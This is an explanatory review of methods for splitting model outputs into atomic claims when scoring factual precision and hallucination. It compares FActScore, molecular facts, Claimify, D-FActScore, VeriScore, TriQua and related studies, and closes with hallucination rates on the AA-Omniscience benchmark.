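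Wanner and colleagues say that the best splitting method gives the best estimate of a text's "true" factual precision. This works when a split contains invented claims or leaves out real ones, since those defects clearly distort the score. But two complete and faithful splits of the Babbage sentence can still give 50% and 0%, and the sentence has no true percentage apart from a choice of units. Evaluators can make their scores easier to interpret by publishing the prompt and examples they used for splitting and, as Min and colleagues recommend, the average number of units per response.

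### How people and models split the same text

People also differ in how they divide a sentence into claims. Wang and colleagues call an atomic claim "subjective and ambiguous". One of their examples is a ChatGPT sentence stating that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and therefore has no king. An evaluator can check this as one claim or two. If it is split in two, the first claim is true and the second is false, so the model gets half credit.

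In one study, ChatGPT and annotators each split 277 sentences containing factual claims into individual claims. They produced different numbers of claims for 66 sentences (24%), with ChatGPT producing more in 48 and fewer in 18. For the other 211 sentences, the number of claims matched and the wording was very similar, with a word overlap of 0.88.

This probably overstates how well people and models agree, because the annotators started from automatically generated claims and edited them. An annotator may leave a reasonable split alone even if they would have split the sentence differently themselves. The human-revised facts in the original FActScore study have the same weakness.

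*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compares how models and people split 635 sentences into atomic facts. The best setup, in which Gemini-3-Pro rewrote each sentence to make sense on its own before splitting it, reached an F1 score of 81.8 out of 100. The score is based on shared words, so some of the shortfall may come from differences in wording rather than in where the sentences were split.

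Detailed instructions do not necessarily lead annotators to split a text into the same facts. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, wrote guidelines for splitting German administrative documents, including rules for pronouns, conditions and statements joined by "and". They revised the guidelines several times and gave a version to seven language models. Agreement still varied widely, whether they compared two people, two models, or a person and a model. Annotators differed most in how finely they split joined or conditional statements, and in whether they repeated a condition in every fact it applied to.

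Schmidt and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to two conflicting aims. A fact should be independent, so that a checker can understand it without the others, but it should also be simple. Making a fact independent usually requires more words, while keeping it short can leave out a condition it depends on. Their evidence on disagreement between people is limited, since only three documents had two human annotators. Administrative rules also contain many conditions, so disagreement may be less common for biographies.

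## Composite facts and the meaning lost by splitting

In hallucination evaluation, a composite fact is usually a single statement that joins an assertion to a detail such as its date, place or condition, as in "The Orrin Street Bridge is closed to trucks in winter." If an evaluator splits off "in winter", the remaining claim is false for most of the year.

In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use "composite fact" differently, to mean a fact that follows from other facts under a rule. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. They trained models from scratch on invented examples of rules and individual facts to study how the two compete for a model's limited memory. At a given model size, adding more rules made the models worse at telling true atomic facts from false ones.

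Xu and colleagues treat "Carol is Alice's grandmother" as composite, but FActScore would probably treat it as atomic. The statement must be true if both of its underlying facts are true. But when a statement bundles several details, its parts can all pass a check even though the whole is false, and a part can fail even though the whole is true.

### Claims that lose their subject

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a response about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that includes the claim "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986." If "she" is replaced only with "Ann Jansson", a checker can find a page about another athlete with the same name and mark the claim as supported, so the claim also has to identify her as the Swedish footballer.

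Rewriting a claim so that it makes sense on its own is called decontextualization, and it can go too far. An evaluator could add that Jansson was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF. A checker would then have to confirm those details as well, and few documents about her would contain them all. Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose two criteria for a rewritten claim:

- Decontextuality: read alone, the claim means what it meant in the response, and it identifies the people and events uniquely.
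- Minimality: of all the rewrites that satisfy decontextuality, it is the one that the most documents support.

If *M* is the set of adequate rewrites and *E*(*m*) is the set of documents that fully support rewrite *m*, the evaluator should choose the *m* in *M* with the largest |*E*(*m*)|, the number of supporting documents. Gunjal and Durrett call the chosen rewrite a "molecular fact". For a man named Jason Martin, "rugby player" is a better description than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys" because more documents are likely to confirm it.

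Nobody can count all those documents, so the method only approximates the second criterion. GPT-4 Turbo identifies the subject of a claim and decides from its own knowledge whether other people share the name. If they do, it picks a type of detail that would distinguish these people, such as profession or birth year, and rewrites the claim using the rest of the response.

To measure the harm from adding too much context to a claim, Gunjal and Durrett had a language model rewrite 812 claims from Factcheck-Bench with two prompts, the one from SAFE and a simpler one with fewer limits on what to add. In one case, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area". They then generated an article that supported the original claim but left out that the album was a compilation. A checker using that article would accept the original claim and reject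 the rewritten one, even though the release date was right.

Rewriting turned supported claims into unsupported ones for 3.94% of the dataset with the SAFE prompt and 13.42% with the simpler one. Gunjal and Durrett read these claims and found that many of the additions were necessary, such as adding "In the US" to "All taxes must be paid by April 15". Unnecessary additions affected 1.7% and 9.6% of the dataset, respectively.

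They argue that even a low rate matters because a biography can contain dozens of claims. For biographies of 30 claims, these rates mean about one affected claim in every two biographies with the SAFE prompt and about three in each biography with the simpler prompt. These figures are probably overestimates, since the generated articles were written to omit the added detail, which real sources often include.

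Gunjal and Durrett also tested the opposite problem, too little context, on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. The biographies come from *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024). A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the page about the right person. The last two columns of the table come from a manual review of 25 claims per method.

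| Version of the claim | Average words | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts on unsupported claims | Minimal | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% | – | – |
| SAFE prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% | 24% | 76% |
| Simpler prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% | 16% | 28% |
| Molecular fact | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% | 52% | 24% |

All three kinds of rewriting helped. The simpler prompt had the highest overall accuracy, so the case for molecular facts depends on the unsupported claims and on a very small manual review. Even with molecular facts, the checker accepted most of the claims it should have rejected.

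### How much context is enough

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that people can't reliably tell whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. In one of their examples, a podcast on electric vehicles features John Smith speaking in favor of government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker might find that he opposes regulating AI or healthcare and mark it false. Another claim, that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount, looks incomplete, but "the court" can only mean the US Supreme Court.

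One proposal is to judge missing context by its effect on the verdict. A language model rewrites the claim with as much context as possible, and the evaluator searches for evidence for each version separately. If the verdicts conflict, the original claim lacked necessary context. A claim can also be supported for the wrong reason. "Miller has been described as an architect" could come from a sentence calling Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies, but a checker might support it with a page about a Miller who designs buildings.

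Metropolitansky and Larson applied this test to four extraction methods, including their own, Claimify, on answers from Microsoft Copilot. The verdicts conflicted for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the method and search engine, not counting cases where the evidence found for the shorter version supported both. For another 7% to 10%, both versions had support, but the evidence for the shorter one did not support the fuller one. Claimify passed the test for just over 80% of its claims and the other methods for 78% to 79%, so the choice of method made little difference. Some of the conflicts may come from chance differences between the two searches.

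Sometimes the text doesn't contain the context needed to interpret a sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that both companies made progress in both fields or that each made progress in one. If the surrounding text says that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, most readers would choose the second reading. If it only calls both companies "environmental pioneers", readers have no basis for choosing.

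Claimify uses a language model to judge whether a group of readers would probably agree on one interpretation of a sentence. If so, it rewrites the sentence to reflect that interpretation and then extracts the claims. It puts implied details in brackets because they are less reliable than stated ones, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". If readers would not agree, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if other parts of the sentence are clear.

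Metropolitansky and Larson criticize the molecular-facts method because it always settles on an interpretation and uses the model's own knowledge to choose it. The second criticism is only partly fair, because the method also uses the response when it rewrites a claim. But forcing an interpretation can produce a claim that the original text never made, and an evaluator would then blame the wrong model for the error.

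Dropping ambiguous sentences also has a drawback, because they no longer count toward the total and a model that writes vaguely has fewer of its statements checked. Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure how accurately Claimify detects ambiguity, so it is hard to know how many checkable sentences it drops.

### True claims in a false account

A text can also be false because of how its claims are combined. Chiang and Lee describe a biography in which Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer, and the death year belongs to another man of the same name, who was in American football. Wikipedia supports every fact in the biography, so the biography's FActScore is 100%, but the person it describes never existed.

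Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks every fact in the group against that page alone. If a group mixes two people, the facts about one of them fail. A biography of John Hemming that combined three men of that name scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

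The experiment used 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, each shared by about 4.6 people on average. The models received five retrieved passages for each name, and annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People described, as a reader sees it | People whose facts appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
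| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Llama often copied sentences from the retrieved passages, which kept the individual facts accurate, but it was worse at distinguishing between the people. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate account of each person. These models are old, and the names were chosen to be difficult, so the gap between the two scores would probably be smaller for ordinary biographies.

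Decontextualization could also expose the error about Dick Hanley, because "The swimmer Dick Hanley died in 1970" is false. It is less useful when the error is in the order of events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent toward Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. A summary that puts the outing with John first suggests that the outing provoked the violence, even though every event in the summary happened.

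The MontageLie benchmark contains reordered versions of 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new story one event at a time, presenting each event as happening after the previous one. The share of event pairs in the wrong order is 80% to 90% in the easiest versions and 5% to 15% in the hardest.

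Zheng and colleagues measured how often a detector scored a correct summary higher than a reordered one. FActScore did so 50.45% of the time, no better than the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o-mini did so 64.23% of the time when it judged the whole summary at once.

They also built a method that checks order, called DoveScore. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", which have no place in a sequence. The score is

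DoveScore = α · *S*<sub>E</sub> · *S*<sub>O</sub> + (1 − α) · *S*<sub>D</sub>,

where *S*<sub>E</sub> and *S*<sub>D</sub> are the shares of events and descriptive facts that the source supports, and α is the share of all facts that are events. *S*<sub>O</sub> is 1 minus the share of pairs of supported events that are in the wrong order.

Suppose the council approved the Orrin Street Bridge, the bridge opened, a flood damaged it, and Ada Finch resigned, in that order. A model's account puts her resignation first, as if she had objected to the project. All four events happened, so factual precision is 100%. But the resignation is out of order with each of the other three events, so three of the six pairs are wrong and *S*<sub>O</sub> is 0.5. The DoveScore is also 0.5 because the account contains no descriptive facts.

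On MontageLie, DoveScore reached 65.25%, far above FActScore but only one point above GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text. On the hardest versions, it was slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini. Checking the order of events recovers some of the information lost by splitting, but a checker that reads the whole text already has most of it. Because the researchers created the errors deliberately, the benchmark doesn't measure how often models reorder events by accident.

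Splitting can also remove the word that connects two facts. Chiang and Lee imagine a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true and the explanation is absurd, but D-FActScore does not check explanations. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, discuss a more realistic case, the claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation without checking whether the victory strengthened the reputation.

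### Dates and conditions cut from a claim

Song and colleagues respond to such cases by splitting sentences less finely. In VeriScore, their evaluation method, a claim describes one event or state "with all necessary modifiers", such as its time and place. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." is one claim with three parts, and it counts as supported only if the evidence supports all three. The model that extracts the claims is also given up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, to fill in missing context. It skips opinions, advice and fiction.

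In *RefChecker*, Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) use much smaller units. They turn a response into triples of subject, relation and object, and label each triple as supported by the reference, contradicted by it or impossible to verify from it. They prefer triples because sentence fragments have no clear boundaries and often overlap. But they acknowledge that a triple can leave out important meaning, and give the example of (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

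TriQua, the method that counts a core statement and its qualifiers as separate units, is an attempt to combine the two approaches. Liu and colleagues introduce it with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The three methods divide it as follows:

- RefChecker produces three triples. One gives France's population as 64.5 million, another says that this population was recorded in 2026, and the last says that it excludes overseas departments.
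- VeriScore keeps the whole sentence as one claim.
- TriQua produces one triple for the population and attaches two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion.

Suppose the figure is correct for 2024 and only the year is wrong. The table shows the share of units that would be supported, first for this sentence alone and then with "France is located in Europe" added, which each method counts as one more unit. VeriScore's published score also depends on the number of supported claims, but the table leaves that out.

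| Method | Population sentence | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| RefChecker, if the checker also rejects the bare population triple | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| VeriScore | 0 of 1 (0%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| TriQua | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The second row is included because the triple ("France", "has population of", "64.5 million") omits the year and the exclusion of the overseas departments. A checker could easily find a higher figure that includes those departments and mark the triple false. The model would then lose credit because the splitter removed a condition that the model had stated correctly.

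TriQua avoids this by showing the checker the triple and its qualifiers together. If the checker finds an error, it also has to mark the wrong words, and only the units containing those words lose credit. The marking can be somewhat arbitrary, though. For example, the checker could mark either the population (64.5 million) or the year (2026) as wrong. The score is 67% either way, but it drops to 33% if the checker marks both.

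Liu and colleagues also tested two altered versions of TriQua on 157 ChatGPT biographies. One counts a triple and its qualifiers as a single unit, and the other keeps duplicates. The table shows how closely each method's scores matched the human scores when the method used their main model, Qwen3.5-397B. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores rise and fall with the human scores, and the Spearman correlation does the same for rankings. For both, 1 is a perfect match.

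| Method | Pearson | Spearman | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 0.892 | 0.879 | 8.47 |
| VeriScore | 0.878 | 0.858 | 8.95 |
| TriQua | 0.893 | 0.873 | 8.21 |
| TriQua, qualifiers not counted separately | 0.882 | 0.862 | 9.20 |
| TriQua, duplicates kept | 0.891 | 0.868 | 8.50 |

TriQua's Pearson correlation with the human scores was between 0.89 and 0.91 for all five models. RefChecker's ranking of the biographies was closer to the human ranking than TriQua's for three of the five, so losing context seems to matter little in this test. When TriQua didn't count qualifiers separately, its error was larger than VeriScore's for every model. Its advantage over VeriScore therefore comes from partial credit, which is also part of the human scoring, and not from better extraction.

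Biographies may also be unusually easy to express as triples. Liu and colleagues extracted claims from 200 longer answers in LongFact, a dataset that includes abstract topics in fields such as psychology. RefChecker produced 5,198 claims and TriQua 10,032. According to two language-model judges, the original text supported 91% to 93% of RefChecker's claims and about 98% of TriQua's. VeriScore's claims were the most likely to make sense on their own, but sometimes added context that was not in the text.

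### The case for small units

The main argument for small units is that they show where an error is. Hu and colleagues point out that a single verdict on a long response is uninformative, and that a checker can overlook an error confined to a few words. In the France example, a developer learns from VeriScore's verdict only that something in the sentence is wrong. A checker using the triples or TriQua can single out the year, which someone correcting the text needs to know.

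Small units also allow partial credit, which is one reason FActScore splits sentences. VeriScore gives the France sentence zero whether only the year is wrong or everything in it is invented.

Song and colleagues agree that short claims are easier to check, and their data support this. Their annotators checked 320 VeriScore claims against Google results and found 55% supported and 2.8% contradicted. For another 40%, the results neither supported nor contradicted at least one part of the claim. One such claim, from a later check, was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The search results did not mention stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together. VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category, so a low score may mainly reflect how hard the claims are to look up.

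Smaller units aren't always more informative. SAFE split a statement about Longwood House into four claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place" and ending with the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. The first is trivial, and the last implies most of the others. Metropolitansky and Larson leave atomicity out of their criteria for this reason. A claim that California banned plastic bags could be split until one of the units is "California exists", and the model would get credit for saying almost nothing.

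Evaluators can give the checker the full claim and ask which part is wrong, as TriQua does. This provides most of the benefits of small units without checking each one in isolation. Evaluators still have to decide how much credit the correct parts deserve. A developer may reasonably want to give the France sentence two-thirds credit, but a reader who needs the population in 2026 still gets the wrong number.

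## Whether splitting text makes checking more accurate

The choice of unit also affects how often the checker is right. The argument for splitting is that a small claim takes less evidence and simpler reasoning to check. *MiniCheck* (2024), a study of automatic checkers, gives the example of a summary sentence saying that airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, and that experts disagree. In the source, the expert disagrees about labor but accepts that airlines can't control the weather. A checker reading the whole sentence could easily miss the error because most of the sentence is right. If an evaluator splits the sentence into four claims, the checker has to judge separately whether experts disagree about the weather.

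The argument against splitting is that each part gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a true claim has four parts, and a checker judges each part correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. If the claim counts as supported only when all four parts do, the checker will accept it 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. To accept 95% of such claims, it would have to judge each part correctly about 98.7% of the time.

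The same rule helps catch false claims. If one of the four parts is false, the checker accepts the claim only if it misses that part and accepts the other three, which happens about 4% of the time. The checker is right on 81% of true claims and 96% of false ones. A checker that read each claim whole and was right on 90% of both kinds would do slightly better on average.

Errors on parts of the same claim are probably not independent, so the real loss of accuracy may be smaller. The loss also matters less for factual precision, where one wrong verdict changes the share of supported claims but doesn't make the whole response fail.

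Splitting can also cause errors before checking begins. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists three: splitting too finely, losing context and leaving references unclear. Such errors harm both the search for evidence and the checking, according to the paper, which cites *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) among its sources.

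### When the document is already supplied

*MiniCheck* tested splitting on datasets in which people had labeled claims as supported or unsupported by a given document. The researchers split each claim into atomic facts, usually two to four, and counted the claim as supported only if the checker labeled every fact as supported.

Splitting raised balanced accuracy for five of the eight checkers, by at most 1.2 percentage points, and lowered it for the other three, by up to 3.3 points. GPT-4 improved from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the cost of running it on the whole test set rose from $107 to $212. The study's own best model lost 1.4 points. The researchers had trained it on examples that required checking several facts at once, so it had less need for a separate splitting step.

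These checkers are old now, and the test didn't require them to find evidence, since every claim came with its document. The researchers acknowledge that splitting may still be necessary for finding evidence. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of real-world claims containing numbers, provides some support for this. Turning each claim into several questions improved the verdicts, especially for claims with conflicting evidence, and the study attributes this to better retrieval for partly correct claims. For example, a search for the whole sentence about the Orrin Street Bridge might find pages about its opening but none about the county record.

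### Separate evidence for each part

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested whether each part of a split claim needs its own evidence. They split 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during five breaking news events into 1,169 parts. Annotators judged each part against news articles and marked the sentences that justified their verdict. The model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each original claim was true or false, except for claims whose truth was unresolved.

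The table shows the results for five versions of the input. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims.

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| The parts, with all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| The parts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| The parts, with all the evidence repeated and the correct verdict on each part | 0.587 |
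| The parts, each with its own evidence and the correct verdict | 0.627 |

The improvement over checking the whole claim is statistically significant in the last row but not in the row above it. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when each part has its own evidence and a reliable verdict. But the model in the last row had the correct answer for every part, so 0.627 is closer to an upper limit than to what a working checker would achieve. Without those answers, splitting the claim and giving each part its own evidence did slightly worse than not splitting it.

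When Qwen3-14B judged the parts itself, the score was 0.596 with separate evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. These figures come from a smaller test set and varied more between runs, so the comparison with the whole claim is uncertain. It is clearer that splitting a claim can lower the score when the evidence is repeated. On MMM-Fact, a larger dataset with no separate evidence for the parts, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

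### Checking the parts against the full claim

An evaluator can also split a claim to collect evidence, then reassemble it for the verdict. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, tried this with three small open models on four fact-checking datasets. They first used a rigid split into who, what, when, where, why and how, which lowered accuracy in ten of the twelve model-dataset pairs, by as much as 27.6 percentage points. The largest losses were on FEVER, a dataset of short claims that often contain only one fact.

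They then added a second step, in which the model checks whether the evidence supports or contradicts the full claim and revises its verdict. In the ten combinations where the rigid split had lowered accuracy, the second step recovered 53.2% of the loss. For the model with the largest loss on FEVER, accuracy was 88.7% on whole claims, 61.1% after the rigid split and 78.7% with the second step.

The rigid template seems to have caused most of the loss in accuracy. When Dey and Collomosse split claims into atomic facts instead, accuracy rose in four of eight combinations and fell in the other four, with changes ranging from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 4.6. These results are about as inconclusive as those in *MiniCheck*.

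Their study also measures whether the evidence a checker cites implies the claim. Accuracy doesn't capture this, because a checker can correctly mark a claim as supported while citing a passage about a different date or event. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B was 67.4% accurate when it read whole claims, but an entailment model found that the cited evidence implied the claim in only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts. With the rigid split and the second step, accuracy fell to 53.8% and that share rose to 68.1%. An evaluator who wants people to be able to inspect the evidence might accept some loss of accuracy, though 13.6 points is a lot.

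### Matching the size of the parts to the checker

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* that each checker has its own best claim size. They measure size by "atomicity", the log₂ of the number of pieces of information in a claim. A claim with one piece has an atomicity of 0, a claim with two has 1, and a claim with four has 2. Higher atomicity therefore means a larger claim, although the name suggests a smaller one.

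To build claims of different sizes, the researchers merged atomic facts from the original FActScore study in pairs, then merged the pairs, and so on. They measured a checker's confidence as the difference between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". When the checkers could retrieve Wikipedia passages, Llama 3 8B was most confident about single facts, an older Llama model about pairs, and a T5 model trained for this task about groups of four.

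Confidence can be measured without labeling the new parts, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.88 across the experiments. Lu and colleagues used it to train a program that decides whether to keep splitting. For claims from Perplexity AI containing two or four facts, their method improved accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points over existing splitting prompts. But for ChatGPT claims containing four facts, their method produced the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy of the five methods in all three checking setups.

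The rule for combining verdicts may explain much of this difference. On the four-fact claims, the older splitting methods repeatedly had the same accuracy: 83.5% in six of twelve results for ChatGPT and 39.2% in five of twelve for Perplexity AI. This would happen if the checker rejected at least one part of every claim, because its accuracy would then equal the share of claims that were false. A method that rejected fewer claims would gain accuracy on Perplexity AI's mostly true claims and lose it on ChatGPT's mostly false ones, even if it were no better at telling true claims from false ones.

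Magomere and colleagues trained a splitter using the accuracy of the final verdict, rather than the checker's confidence, and a checklist for the quality of the parts. It reached an average macro-F1 of 71.75% over six tests with about 8 parts per text, compared with 65.5% and about 23 parts for the FActScore prompt. Much of that gap did not require training, because the VeriScore prompt, which keeps dates and places attached to the claim, scored 69.8%, also with about 8 parts.

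### Compound claims

*CREDENCE*, which limits each claim to one verifiable assertion, reports the largest gains from splitting. It used an 8-billion-parameter model to split claims from five public datasets, and a version of the same model trained for entailment to check them. The table gives the accuracy with no splitting, with the *CREDENCE* splitter and with the FActScore prompt.

| Dataset | Whole claim | *CREDENCE* split | FActScore prompt |
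|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |

The researchers illustrate the gain on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, with two claims about a gene variant's effects on nerve cells. Both include the same two correct statements about proteins. They differ on whether the variant delays the degeneration of certain nerve cells, which the evidence supports, or causes it. The checker accepted both claims when they were whole, but rejected the part about causing degeneration after the claims were split.

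This is a good example of how true parts can make a false one harder to notice, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gain of 26 percentage points. Of the 188 SciFact claims, 124 are false, so a checker that rejected everything would be 66% accurate, well above the result for whole claims. Some of the gain could therefore come from the checker rejecting more claims. The paper also gives two different rules for combining the verdicts on the parts. In one place the majority decides, and in another a single refuted part is enough to reject the claim. Only 12% of the claims join separate assertions with a conjunction, which is too few to produce a 26-point gain on their own.

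Splitting with the FActScore prompt did worse than not splitting on three of the datasets, and scored almost 20 points lower on CovidFact. The researchers attribute this to splitting too finely and losing important wording. In one case the prompt dropped "1,000" from "1,000 years", and in another it changed what people "said they thought" into a statement of what they believed.

### Claims and sentences without outside evidence

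Some detectors look for inconsistency between a model's answers to the same prompt instead of checking them against a reference. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared such detectors on claims and on sentences. They had five models write biographies and answers about science and geography, and sampled ten more responses to each prompt. One simple method scores a claim by how strongly the other responses imply it.

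They report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct unit gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best method's AUROC for claims ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 across the ten combinations of model and dataset. No method exceeded 0.716 for sentences, and the best AUROC was higher for claims than for sentences in every combination.

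Checking claims and checking sentences differ in difficulty, though. Depending on the model and dataset, 65% to 79% of the claims were correct, compared with 35% to 58% of the sentences, since one wrong detail can make a sentence incorrect. The researchers also removed subjective claims but kept every sentence. A more direct test would combine the claim scores into a verdict on each sentence and compare it with the verdict from scoring the whole sentence.

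Smaller units also did worse with methods that turn a unit into a question, ask the model that question several times and compare the answers. In seven of the ten combinations, the best of these methods had a higher AUROC for sentences than for claims. To explain this, Bouchard and colleagues use the example of a claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. If the question is what her profession was, the model can correctly answer "comedian" one time and "writer" the next, and the method counts the variation as a sign of error. The original sentence lists all her professions, so the question made from it has one complete answer.

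### When splitting is likely to help

The case for splitting is strongest when a claim contains several assertions that could be true or false independently and the evaluator has to search for evidence on each. The search should return separate evidence for each part, and each part needs to keep the names, dates and conditions its meaning depends on. Showing the checker the full claim before the final verdict restores some of the context that splitting removes.

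Whether splitting helps also depends on the checker's ability. According to Lu and colleagues, *Decomposition Dilemmas* found that splitting helps weaker checkers more than stronger ones because it gives them simpler claims. A strong model that already has the right document may gain nothing from splitting a short sentence, and each extra part adds to the cost.

Evaluators can test whether splitting improves accuracy by running the same checker with and without it on claims that people have labeled. They should report accuracy on true and false claims separately. Otherwise, a stricter rule for combining the verdicts on the parts, which rejects more claims, can look like better checking when most of the claims are false and worse checking when most are true.

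## Hallucination rates over questions

When a question has a short answer, such as a name or a date, an evaluator can give one verdict per question and doesn't have to split anything. Most of the disagreement is then about the total. For a model that answers *c* questions correctly and *i* incorrectly and declines *a*, evaluators use three different rates:

- Wrong over all questions, *i* / (*c* + *i* + *a*): how often asking a question produces a wrong answer.
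- Wrong over attempted questions, *i* / (*c* + *i*): how often an answer is wrong, once the model gives one.
- Wrong over non-correct responses, *i* / (*i* + *a*): how often the model answers wrongly instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't get right.

Suppose two invented models each take a test of 100 questions. Model C almost always answers, and model D often declines.

| | Model C | Model D |
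|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 40 |
| Wrong | 8 | 15 |
| Declined | 2 | 45 |
| Wrong over all questions | 8% | 15% |
| Wrong over attempted questions | 8.2% | 27.3% |
| Wrong over non-correct responses | 80% | 25% |

C has the lower hallucination rate by the first two totals, but by the third its rate is more than three times D's. Of the ten questions C did not get right, it answered eight wrongly. D did not get 60 right, but it declined to answer 45 of them.

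The third rate equals the first divided by the share of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it can rise when a model improves. If D learned the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined, it would have 70 right, 15 wrong and 15 declined. It would make no new mistakes, but its third rate would double from 25% to 50%. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one would have a rate of 100%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

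### How AA-Omniscience grades an answer

Artificial Analysis uses the third rate in its benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous ones. The models have no web search, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The researchers also selected questions that were difficult for leading models, so the rates don't estimate how often a model is wrong in ordinary use.

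Another language model gives each response one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain is "not attempted". Partially correct answers count in the total but not as errors, so they lower the hallucination rate just as declining to answer does.

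The grading instructions also cover hedged guesses. In one example, the question is who proposed a philosophical thought experiment, and the sample response is that the answer is unknown but could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the grade is "not attempted". The same rule would presumably keep a wrong hedged guess from being graded "incorrect", so this benchmark's definition depends partly on how confidently an answer is stated. The benchmark is much stricter about precision. Giving a software version as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" is graded "incorrect", although the instructions describe that answer as correct but incomplete.

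The benchmark's main result is a net score, originally called the Omniscience Index. It is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so it runs from −100 to 100. C would score 82 and D would score 25, even though D has the lower hallucination rate.

### The leaderboard in December 2026

The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, along with 600 it had published, and corrected others. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

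Claude Fable 5.2 leads v1.1 with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between the two is the share of all questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. The benchmark calculates the hallucination rate by dividing this share by the 21% of questions the model failed to get right, which gives about 57%. Because these figures are rounded, the exact rate could be from 51% to 63%. Over attempted questions, the rate is only 12% or 13%.

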